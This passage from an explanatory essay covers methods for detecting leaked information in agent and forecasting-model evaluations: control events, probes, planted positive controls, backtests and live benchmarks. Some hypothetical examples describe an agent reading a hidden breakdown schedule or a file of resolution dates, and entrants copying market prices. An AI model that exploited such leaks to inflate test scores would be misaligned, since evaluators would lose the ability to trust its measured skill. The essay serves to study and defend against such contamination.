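An agent can be well prepared without foreknowledge. If it makes a backup at every step, it will have a fresh copy before every breakdown, but over 1,000 steps about 980 of its backups will not be followed by a breakdown. Its *A* will be the number of breakdowns minus 20, which is zero on average.

That score can still vary by luck, because the number of breakdowns has a standard deviation of about 4.4. The researcher can reduce this noise by subtracting the agent's average backup rate over all earlier steps from each *x*ₜ. An agent that always makes a backup will then score zero from the second step onwards. The average must not include later steps, for reasons given below in the section on the presentiment debate.

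Reactions can look like anticipation if the records are imprecise. In the example above, the backup at step 31 may have been a response to the breakdown at that step. If the breakdown log's clock is a few seconds ahead of the agent log's clock, the backup could appear to come before the breakdown. Numbering all events with a single counter prevents this confusion.

Timing cues, such as the network slowdown in the first section, are harder to rule out. A program that starts an audit may also write a log entry that the agent can read. An agent that responds to such a cue will have a high *A* without having seen the schedule. A high *A* shows that the agent's behavior is associated with the coming trigger, but not how the agent got the information.

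The researcher can investigate this by varying when the triggers are drawn. In half of the runs, the computer draws the whole schedule beforehand and stores it in its usual place. In the other half, it records the agent's action at each step before drawing the next trigger. If *A* is high only when the schedule is drawn beforehand, the agent has probably read the schedule or noticed the preparations. If *A* is high in both halves, the researcher should suspect a fault in the records or the draw.

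A variation on catch trials can show whether the agent is responding to the schedule or to the cue. At some randomly chosen steps, the simulation slows the network as if preparing a breakdown, but no breakdown follows. If the agent makes a backup after 60% of the slowdowns, whether or not a breakdown follows, and at only 5% of other steps, it is responding to the slowdown. The simulation can remove the cue by carrying out the same preparations at every step.

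### The presentiment debate

Psychologists and parapsychologists have long looked for bodily signs of anticipation. *Investigating expectation effects using multiple physiological measures* (Siller, Ambach and Vaitl, 2015) describes an early proposal, made by A. J. Good in 1946, to flash a light at random intervals in a dark room and check whether a person's brain waves predicted the flashes.

In most later experiments, people saw calm and arousing pictures in random order while researchers recorded their skin conductance, heart rate or brain activity. Presentiment is a supposed bodily response to a picture before it appears, unlike the conscious guesses in Bem's curtain experiment. *Predicting the unpredictable* (Mossbridge, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2014) defends the evidence for presentiment, citing a combined analysis of 26 studies that found an average effect of 0.21 standard deviations.

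The main conventional explanation is expectation bias. Suppose a person becomes a little tenser with each calm picture, feeling that an arousing one must be due, and relaxes once it comes. If the order is random, that feeling is mistaken, and tension should be equally high, on average, before both kinds of picture when the researcher pools all the trials correctly. This equality no longer holds if the researcher calculates an average for each person and then averages across people.

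### Three coin flips

An example shows why. Suppose we flip a fair coin three times and calculate the share of flips immediately after a head that are also heads. The table lists all eight equally likely sequences. The last column applies the anticipation statistic, with *x* equal to 1 after a head and *h* equal to 1/2.

| Sequence | Flips after a head | Share that are heads | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
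| HHH | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | −1/2 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | −1/2 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | +1/2 |
| THT | 1 | 0 | −1/2 |
| TTH | 0 | – | 0 |
| TTT | 0 | – | 0 |

In six of the eight possible sequences of three coin flips, at least one flip follows a head. The share of those flips that are heads averages 2.5/6, or 5/12, across the six sequences, although the coin is fair. Each sequence has equal weight in this average, so HHH, which contains two heads that follow a head, counts no more than HTT, which contains one tail that follows a head. Counting the flips that follow a head together across all the sequences gives four heads out of eight, as expected.

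Let heads stand for calm pictures and tails for arousing ones. On average, 7/12 of the pictures that follow a calm picture are arousing. If people tense up after every calm picture, their tension will seem to predict the next picture more often than it should.

The values of *A* add up to zero. The statistic avoids the bias because it doesn't divide by a count that depends on the outcomes, and because it subtracts the known probability instead of the frequency in that sequence. Subtracting an average that includes later steps would bring the bias back, since an agent's later behavior can depend on whether a trigger happened. The bias would also return if a researcher calculated the difference between the rate of backups before breakdowns and the rate at other steps for each run, then averaged those differences.

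### How much expectation bias can explain

The bias shrinks as the number of trials grows. With 40 coin flips, the average share of heads after a head is about 48.7%. This bias is small, but so are presentiment effects. If a person's tension depended only on whether the last picture was calm, and both kinds of picture were equally likely, 40 trials would produce an apparent effect of roughly 0.16 standard deviations. Measurement noise would reduce this figure, and tension that kept building over several calm pictures could increase it.

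Mossbridge and colleagues consider expectation bias an unlikely explanation. They argue that if it were responsible, people would show more activity before an arousing picture when a larger number of calm ones had come before it. Researchers in 19 of the 26 studies looked for this pattern or used a similar method, and none found that expectation could explain the results. Mossbridge and colleagues also say that if the order of the pictures were responsible, the effect would be smaller in studies with more trials, but it was not.

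In *We should have seen this coming*, Schwarzkopf (2014) replies that the usual test has little power, because long runs of calm pictures are rare and tension needn't increase by the same amount with each one. He also points out that an arousing picture may affect the body for so long that it distorts the baseline for the next trial. Past pictures could also influence the signal in this way, and the bias in the averages could then make that influence look like foresight.

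Schwarzkopf's objection about the mix of pictures is less convincing on its own. Many studies showed about two calm pictures for every arousing one, and he argues that people can learn this ratio. But if each picture is drawn independently, knowing the ratio would change expectations equally before both kinds of picture. Expectations would differ between the two only if the order were also predictable, for example because the researcher used a fixed number of each kind, as in the card decks discussed earlier.

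To test the effect of predictable sequences, Siller and colleagues had 154 people steal 10 of 50 objects from an office in a mock theft, then measured their bodily responses while questioning them about the objects. Responses in the five seconds before an object appeared on the screen did not differ significantly between stolen and unstolen objects. But when the objects were shown by category and without repeats, skin conductance fell significantly over runs of unstolen objects leading up to a stolen one. A test only for rising tension could therefore miss an effect of expectation. Siller and colleagues caution that their design was too different from earlier ones to settle whether expectation explains presentiment.

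Analyzing only each person's first trial removes the influence of earlier pictures. Mossbridge and colleagues report that this gave a larger effect in one study. This counts against expectation bias in that study, but researchers need to confirm it in experiments with this analysis planned in advance. The anticipation statistic would also remove the bias while using all the trials.

### Probes of internal activity

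A researcher can also look for anticipation inside a model by training a probe to predict from the model's internal activity at step *t* whether a breakdown will happen at step *t* + 1. If the hazard is constant and no information has leaked, the probe should do no better than chance on new runs.

A constant hazard is as important here as it is for behavior. If the hazard rises over time, a probe can predict breakdowns fairly well by detecting how many steps have passed. Bausenhart and Ulrich note that researchers have tracked the hazard in recordings of people's brain activity. *Tracking Temporal Hazard in the Human Electroencephalogram Using a Forward Encoding Model* also found that people responded faster when the hazard was higher, which they can do without knowing when the target will appear.

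With a hazard of 2%, a probe that always predicts "no breakdown" is right 98% of the time, so the researcher should treat the probe's probabilities as forecasts and calculate the leakage statistic *T*.

The probe also needs testing on runs that were not used to train it. If it takes 4,096 numbers from each step and is trained on data from only 1,000 steps, even a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. A probe that does well on new examples of a familiar kind may still do poorly on other kinds. In *The Model's Tell*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to detect attempts to extract confidential text from language models. One version used the probabilities that a Llama model gave to the last 20 tokens of the input. Its AUROC was 0.954 on familiar types of attack but only 0.611 on new ones, where 0.5 is chance.

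Researchers often check a probe by shuffling the labels, which here means assigning the breakdowns to random steps after the run, then training and testing the probe again. If the probe still beats chance, the procedure is flawed. For example, copies of the same step may be in both the training and test data, so the probe can memorize their labels.

The shuffled-label control does not detect leaked information about the breakdowns. Suppose the network slows before each breakdown and the model's activity reflects the slowdown. A probe trained on the real breakdowns will beat chance on new runs, while one trained on shuffled labels will fail because shuffling breaks the link between slowdown and label. That failure shows that the probe isn't simply memorizing labels, but it does not show whether the model foresaw the breakdown or responded to a cue.

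Shuffling can also miss a fault in the procedure. Suppose the probe has to predict whether a breakdown will happen within the next ten steps. If there is one at step 60, steps 50 to 59 all have the label "yes". The agent is probably doing similar work throughout, so its activity at step 55 will resemble its activity at steps 54 and 56. If the researcher divides individual steps at random between training and test data, the probe can label step 55 correctly just because it resembles neighboring steps in the training data. Shuffling the labels one by one means neighboring steps no longer reliably share a label, so the probe fails and the procedure looks sound.

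A second random schedule, independent of the first as Rescorla's two timers were of each other, would reveal this fault. The researcher draws it with the same hazard but never uses it to cause breakdowns, then trains the probe to predict these imaginary events. Their labels also come in runs of ten, so a probe that benefits from training on steps next to the test steps will beat chance on events that never happened. Keeping each run entirely in either the training or the test data removes the problem.

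## What chance-level performance does and does not show

Suppose the model in the example backtest gets 200 of the 400 control events right, exactly the chance level. It also gets 80% of the real questions right, and half of these have "yes" outcomes. It is tempting to conclude that the 80% comes from forecasting. But the argument for control events only shows that a model without leaked information will score at chance. It doesn't show that a model scoring at chance has no leaked information. To draw that conclusion, the researcher needs four more premises:

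1. The test has enough control events to detect any leak large enough to matter.
2. Every route that could bring the real answers to the model could also bring it the control outcomes.
3. Leaked information helps the model as much on the control events as on the real questions.
4. The real questions contain no cues that the control events lack.

### A counterexample to each premise

A test with too few events can easily miss a leak. If 400 outcomes are set by fair coin flips, a model that only guesses will average 200 hits. If 5% of the outcomes leak, the model will average 210, and a test that takes 217 or more hits as evidence of a leak will miss it about three times in four. Even a score of exactly 200 is compatible with a leak of up to about 8%.

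Some leakage can reveal the answers to real questions but not the results of coin tosses. Suppose the model's training data include news from after the supposed date of the forecast. No article reports who won a certain election, but many mention a finance minister from the winning party, so the model can work out the result. A coin toss has no such consequences, so the model could learn its result only from a page that states it. Zhang and Stadie describe leakage through training as an indirect flow of this kind, because later events determine both the answer and much of the model's training text.

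Some leaked information helps an agent only on real questions. Suppose an agent finds a file that lists the date on which each question resolved, but not the answers. For "Will this company go bankrupt by December?", a date in August means the answer is yes, because the question could not resolve to "no" before the deadline. The researcher settled all the coin tosses on one day, so their dates don't help the agent predict the results.

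Real questions can contain cues that the control events lack. Suppose a prediction market adds a clarification to a question when traders disagree about whether the event has happened. If the researcher copies the final wording, the clarification suggests that something happened, and the model can lean towards "yes". Traders don't disagree about how a coin landed, so the control events have no clarifications, and chance-level performance on them doesn't rule out this leak.

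In the last three cases, the model would score at chance on the control events however many the researcher added.

### A constant 50% passes

Chance-level performance on the coin tosses is not evidence of forecasting skill. A program that always answers 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 on them, and if it has to pick a side, it will get about 200 right. No forecaster can expect to do better. A faulty model that returns 0.5 whenever it fails to read a question will also pass. Any evidence of skill has to come from the real questions, where the program that always answers 0.5 would again score 0.25.

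### What a backtest can't reveal by itself

Auditors who have no control events often compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. But four of the five models that Zhang and Stadie tested did significantly better on older questions even when they could not have memorized any of the outcomes.

For those four models, the gaps in Brier score improvement over the market traders' own forecast ranged from 0.044 to 0.061, which are large differences. Zhang and Stadie then restricted all five models to the same short period, from March to July 2026. Every gap fell to 0.017 or less, and none was statistically significant. The gap for GPT-5.5 shrank from 0.061 to 0.008. The original gaps had apparently depended on the length of the period the questions covered, since a model has more information about the months just after its cutoff than about later ones.

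Their theorem explains why more data would not help. Let *m* be a model's average Brier score on questions that resolved before its cutoff, and let *m*₀ be the score it would have had with legitimate information only. The leak improved the score by

*B* = *m*₀ − *m*

The researcher can measure *m* in the backtest but not *m*₀, which could be anywhere from *m* (if nothing leaked) to 1 (the worst possible score). The benefit from leakage could therefore be anything from 0 to 1 − *m*, or from 0 to 0.90 if *m* is 0.10. Adding questions makes the estimate of *m* more precise but does not narrow this range.

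If we assume the model would at least have matched a constant forecast of 0.5, the range narrows to between 0 and 0.15, which still includes both a clean test and a model with no skill.

### Half a leak gives three quarters of the benefit

Zhang and Stadie also calculate how much a partial leak improves a score. Suppose that a model's honest forecast would have been *f*, and that leaked information moves it a fraction *w* of the way towards the outcome *o*. The new forecast is (1 − *w*)*f* + *wo*. Its error is 1 − *w* times the honest error, so its Brier score is (1 − *w*)² times the honest score *b*. The improvement is

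*b* − (1 − *w*)²*b* = *b* × *w*(2 − *w*)

A vague memory of the outcome can distort a backtest nearly as much as a clear one. Suppose the forecast without a leak is 0.3 and the event happens, so its Brier score *b* is 0.49. If a leak moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.65, the score falls to about 0.12. This drop is 75% of the improvement that knowing the outcome would give. Moving the forecast 30% of the way gives 51%.

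The formula also shows that a leak helps substantially only if the outcome was surprising, which makes *b* large, and the training data covered it well, which makes *w* large. If the forecast without the leak was 0.9 and the event happened, *b* is 0.01 and the leak can improve the score by almost nothing. An average leakage rate can hide this difference, because a model that has memorized a few famous surprises may gain more than one that has memorized hundreds of predictable results.

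To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model further on the same 95 million tokens of general text, mixed with invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions. The reports stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. The number of reports per question varied at random from 0 to 64. On questions with no reports, the two copies had almost the same Brier score. One report improved the informed copy's score by about 0.01, 16 reports by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063.

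With 64 reports, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted more than 0.128 for the hardest questions because it used the same *w* for every question. The leak moved the model about halfway to the truth on the easier questions but only 16% of the way on the hardest.

### A known honest score on the control events

For control events, at least, we can calculate the missing *m*₀, the Brier score the model would have had without the leak. A model that would have forecast 0.5 for every coin toss would have scored 0.25. If its actual average is 0.16, the leak improved its score by 0.09. If the leak moved every forecast the same fraction *w* of the way to the actual outcome, then (1 − *w*)² = 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, so *w* = 0.2.

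To correct the score on the real questions, the researcher has to assume a value of *w* for them too. Suppose that the model's Brier score there is 0.09:

| *w* on the real questions | Honest Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 |

With a *w* of 0.4, the model's honest forecasts would be no better than a constant 0.5. The researcher can't tell from the control events which row is right. In the experiment with the Qwen model, *w* varied about threefold between easy and hard questions, even though the planted reports stated the outcome the same way for both. Similarly, a *w* of 0 on the control events doesn't mean that *w* is 0 on the real questions.

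Zhang and Stadie avoid this problem by using real questions as the reference. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually after a model's cutoff, whereas memorized outcomes stop there, so a sudden drop in the score at the cutoff suggests leakage. Another option is to compare the model with one that has a different cutoff and can't have seen the outcomes. When they used other companies' models for comparison, they found no significant drop for any of four leading models at its own cutoff. When they compared GPT-5.5 with live forecasts that related models had made earlier, they found a drop of 0.078 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124), which they describe as a sign of contamination rather than an accusation.

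These methods can also mislead if the comparison model's performance without leakage doesn't change over time in the same way as the tested model's. When Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo for comparison, a model that had shown no significant leakage appeared to gain 0.055.

The drop at the cutoff can also include side effects. About 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", and the informed Qwen copy lowered its probability of "yes" by about 0.10 even on questions with no planted report. This shift did little harm on the earlier questions, where "yes" outcomes were rare, but worsened its Brier score by 0.028 on the later ones. This was one reason the drop at the cutoff, 0.052, was about twice the average benefit per question. Coin tosses with even odds would not reveal a model's gain from such a shift, because favouring "no" does not produce more correct predictions on them.

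### CleanScore and its transport radius

In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) propose a way to state how far a control might differ from the real test. They study benchmarks with published questions rather than forecasts. For each question, they compare a model's accuracy on the published wording with its accuracy on two new rewrites that keep the numbers and the answer. A model that has memorized the wording should do better on the original.

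But a rewrite may also be slightly harder for reasons unrelated to memory. To measure this, Opoku and Banahene created a control bank of 60 mathematics and 40 science questions, each with a first version and two rewrites. None of the questions had ever been public, so a gap in scores between versions can't come from memorization.

The gap might still be different for the published benchmark. They call the largest difference they allow for the transport radius, *ρ*. Suppose the gap on the benchmark is between *L* and *U*, and the gap in the control bank is between *L*ᶜ and *U*ᶜ. The part due to memorization then lies between

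*L* − *U*ᶜ − *ρ* and *U* − *L*ᶜ + *ρ*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the benchmark gap is between 4 and 10 percentage points, the control gap is between −1 and 3, and *ρ* is 2. Memorization could then account for anything from −1 to 13 points, so the benchmark gap doesn't prove that any memorization occurred.

*ρ* can't be determined from the data, and choosing too small a value gives false confidence. In simulations where the two gaps differed by 5 points, the interval contained the true value 44.5% of the time with a radius of 0, 93.1% with a radius of 2.5 points, and nearly always with a radius of 5 points.

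A researcher could apply the same idea to control events. A score of 200 out of 400 is compatible with a leak of up to about 8% of the outcomes. If the researcher allows the leaked share to be up to 10 percentage points higher on the real questions, the upper limit for those questions is 18%. The model's accuracy on the remaining real questions would then be at least (0.80 − 0.18)/0.82, or about 76%, compared with the measured 80% on all the real questions. Readers can substitute their own number for the 10 points.

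### Planted leaks that stayed invisible

Opoku and Banahene audited five open models on 200 questions from each of two benchmarks, and none met their criteria for memorization. To see how much this result showed, they tested their rule in simulations. It detected an artificial advantage of ten percentage points in only 5% of audits on one benchmark and 11% on the other, largely because the control banks were so small.

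They also trained four small models on the published wording of 100 mathematics questions and left another 100 out for comparison. They repeated the training four times for each model. On average, the leak raised accuracy by 25 points on the wording used in training and by 19 points on rewrites that the models had never seen. The audit measures only the difference, about 6 points. An estimated 76% of the leak's effect was therefore invisible to it, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%. (The figure can exceed 100% if a leak helps more on the rewrites than on the original.)

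The visible gap had the wrong sign for one model, StableLM. The leak raised its accuracy by 18 points on the published wording and 21 points on the rewrites, so the audit would have found a slight disadvantage on the published wording. The researchers had deliberately and heavily contaminated these small models, and the size of the effect varied about fourfold between them, so the 76% is not an estimate for large commercial models.

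Comparing accuracy on the original and rewritten questions did not reveal a leak on the science benchmark, because the researchers had left the answer options unchanged. Training StableLM on the correct answers raised its accuracy by 49 points on the original questions and 51 points on the rewrites, since the model had learned which answer text was right. A larger sample would not have fixed this, because the fault was in the choice of control.

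### Positive controls

In a positive control, the researcher plants a known leak to see whether the test detects it, as in the experiments above. Without one, a researcher who gets a chance-level result doesn't know whether nothing leaked or the test was unable to detect a leak.

For the example backtest, the researcher could write 100 spare control events and randomly choose 50 whose outcomes will appear on wrongly dated pages in the search tool. If the model gets 46 of those 50 right and about half of the others, the control events can detect this kind of leak. If it gets only 26 of the 50 right, it probably didn't look up the questions or didn't use what it found, and 200 hits in the main test are little evidence about leaks through search.

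A further check could show whether the model uses leaked information equally on both kinds of event. The researcher takes 100 spare real questions and plants an answer to each, chosen by coin toss, so about half of the planted answers are wrong. A model that ignores them will match about 50, even if it is an excellent forecaster, because the coin tosses are unrelated to the events. If it matches 80, it followed about 60 of them and matched half of the other 40 by chance. The researcher then repeats the test with 100 spare control events. If the model follows about 60 there too, the third premise is plausible for this route. If it follows only 10, the control events are a poor guide to how it treats real questions.

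These runs must stay separate from the main test, because planted answers would spoil the real scores and might lead the model to discount its sources. The planted leak should also resemble the leak the researcher is worried about. A much more obvious leak will make the test look more sensitive than it is.

A positive control can fail too. In their first attempt on the science benchmark, Opoku and Banahene trained a model on questions followed by lines such as "Answer: A." Their scoring program didn't use letters, but compared the probability the model assigned to the text of each option. The training taught the model to prefer whichever option had come first in the list, and its accuracy on the leaked questions fell 18 points below its starting level. The usual measure of training progress looked normal. The researchers noticed the failure only because they had decided beforehand how much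 the leak had to raise accuracy on the trained wording before they would interpret any other result.

### How often a leaky test would pass

*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) explains why such checks matter. It measures the strength of evidence by a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The second probability usually determines how strong the evidence is, but people tend to look at the first.

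The main example is software that reconstructs what a person is seeing from a brain scan. A genuine reconstruction might look realistic 95% of the time. If the image generator can fill in plausible details by itself, a reconstruction that contains almost nothing from the brain may look realistic 90% of the time. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so a realistic picture is almost no evidence that the reconstruction is genuine. If the test is instead to identify the correct picture among 100, a genuine reconstruction might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time, a ratio of 90.

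The same calculation shows how informative a pass on the control events is. Suppose a model passes if it gets fewer than 217 of the 400 right. A model without leaked information passes about 95% of the time. The table gives the pass rates for models with different leaks, assuming they guess whenever they haven't seen the outcome.

| Leak | Chance of passing | Likelihood ratio for "no leak" |
|---|---|---|
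| 20% of outcomes | 1% | about 100 |
| 10% of outcomes | 36% | 2.6 |
| 5% of outcomes | 74% | 1.3 |
| Any share of the real answers, but no control outcomes | 95% | 1 |

A pass is strong evidence against a 20% leak that affects both kinds of event, but no evidence against a leak that affects only the real questions. The researcher can calculate the first three rows from the binomial distribution, but only a positive control can show whether the assumptions behind them are realistic. The result also covers only the route the researcher tested, so a pass rate for leaks through web pages does not apply to answers learned in training.

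Kamitani and Shirakawa also recommend putting a control through the whole analysis, including any choices the researcher makes along the way. Suppose the researcher tries 30 versions of the instructions to the model and reports the one that does best on 400 real questions. If every version is really 60% accurate and their errors are independent, the best will score about 65% by luck. On the control events, that version will still get about 200 right, so the inflated score goes unnoticed. If the researcher also selects the best of the 30 versions on the control events, it will get about 220 right. The extra 20 hits, or 5 percentage points, show how much the selection can add. (Versions of instructions for one model usually make similar errors, so the real effect would be smaller.)

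### The case for live tests

These difficulties may be a reason to replace backtests with live tests, where the answers can't leak because they don't exist yet. Epoch AI describes ForecastBench as having no risk of training contamination for this reason. In a live test, the researcher also doesn't have to guess how answers might leak or whether the model treats control events like real questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites leaks as a reason to distrust backtest-based claims that models match the best human forecasters.

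Live tests are also practical. ForecastBench collects new questions and updates its results automatically every night. For questions based on public datasets, Karger and colleagues ask for forecasts at eight time horizons. The shortest is seven days, so the first results arrive quickly. For a public claim that a model can forecast, a well-run live test is better evidence than a backtest, even one that includes control events.

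### What live tests leave in place

A live test still needs an accurate record of what the model forecast and when. If someone can replace a forecast after the event, the test has the same weakness as a backtest. Control events with later draws can reveal such replacements, as described earlier.

Rules for missing answers can also affect results. If a model gives no forecast for a prediction-market question, ForecastBench fills in the market's own forecast from the day the answers were due, so an entrant that left all these questions blank would score as well as the market. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem too generous, but they wanted entrants to gain nothing by copying prices from the market's website. The best models answered every question, so the rule did not affect them. Control events would not expose this problem, because the equivalent rule would replace a blank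 answer with the true odds, and the entrant would score at chance.

Control events such as coin tosses also can't detect whether a forecaster copies market prices, a shortcut that needs no leaked outcome, because they have no market price to copy. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* suggests that some entrants probably copy the price instead of doing their own analysis. Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it employs superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. But an independent analysis, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), also found that the market price was hard to beat. It examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had been given, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests.

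In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a p-value of 0.41 for the difference between superforecasters and the entry from the company Cassi AI. As with a chance-level score on control events, failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. Good Judgment also points out that the superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024, while newer models answer different ones. The organizers adjust the scores for difficulty, so the comparison depends on that adjustment. They plan a new round with superforecasters in fall 2026.

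Scoring rules can also be flawed. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged an error after a reader asked whether its 0–100% scale, the Brier Index, was still strictly proper. For a single question, the index is 100 × (1 − |*f* − *o*|), where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance would expect to score 58 by forecasting 0.7 but 70 by forecasting 1, so the index rewards exaggeration. The institute explained that this doesn't affect the ranking on ForecastBench.

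The most serious practical problem with live tests is the wait for questions to resolve. Good forecasts a week ahead don't show that a model can forecast a year ahead, and by the time one-year questions resolve, the models that answered them are likely to be out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* estimated that models' Brier scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. The best model at the time scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, so a year of progress at that rate would close four fifths of the gap. A developer choosing between two versions of a model this month can use a backtest with control events, then enter the chosen version in a live test.
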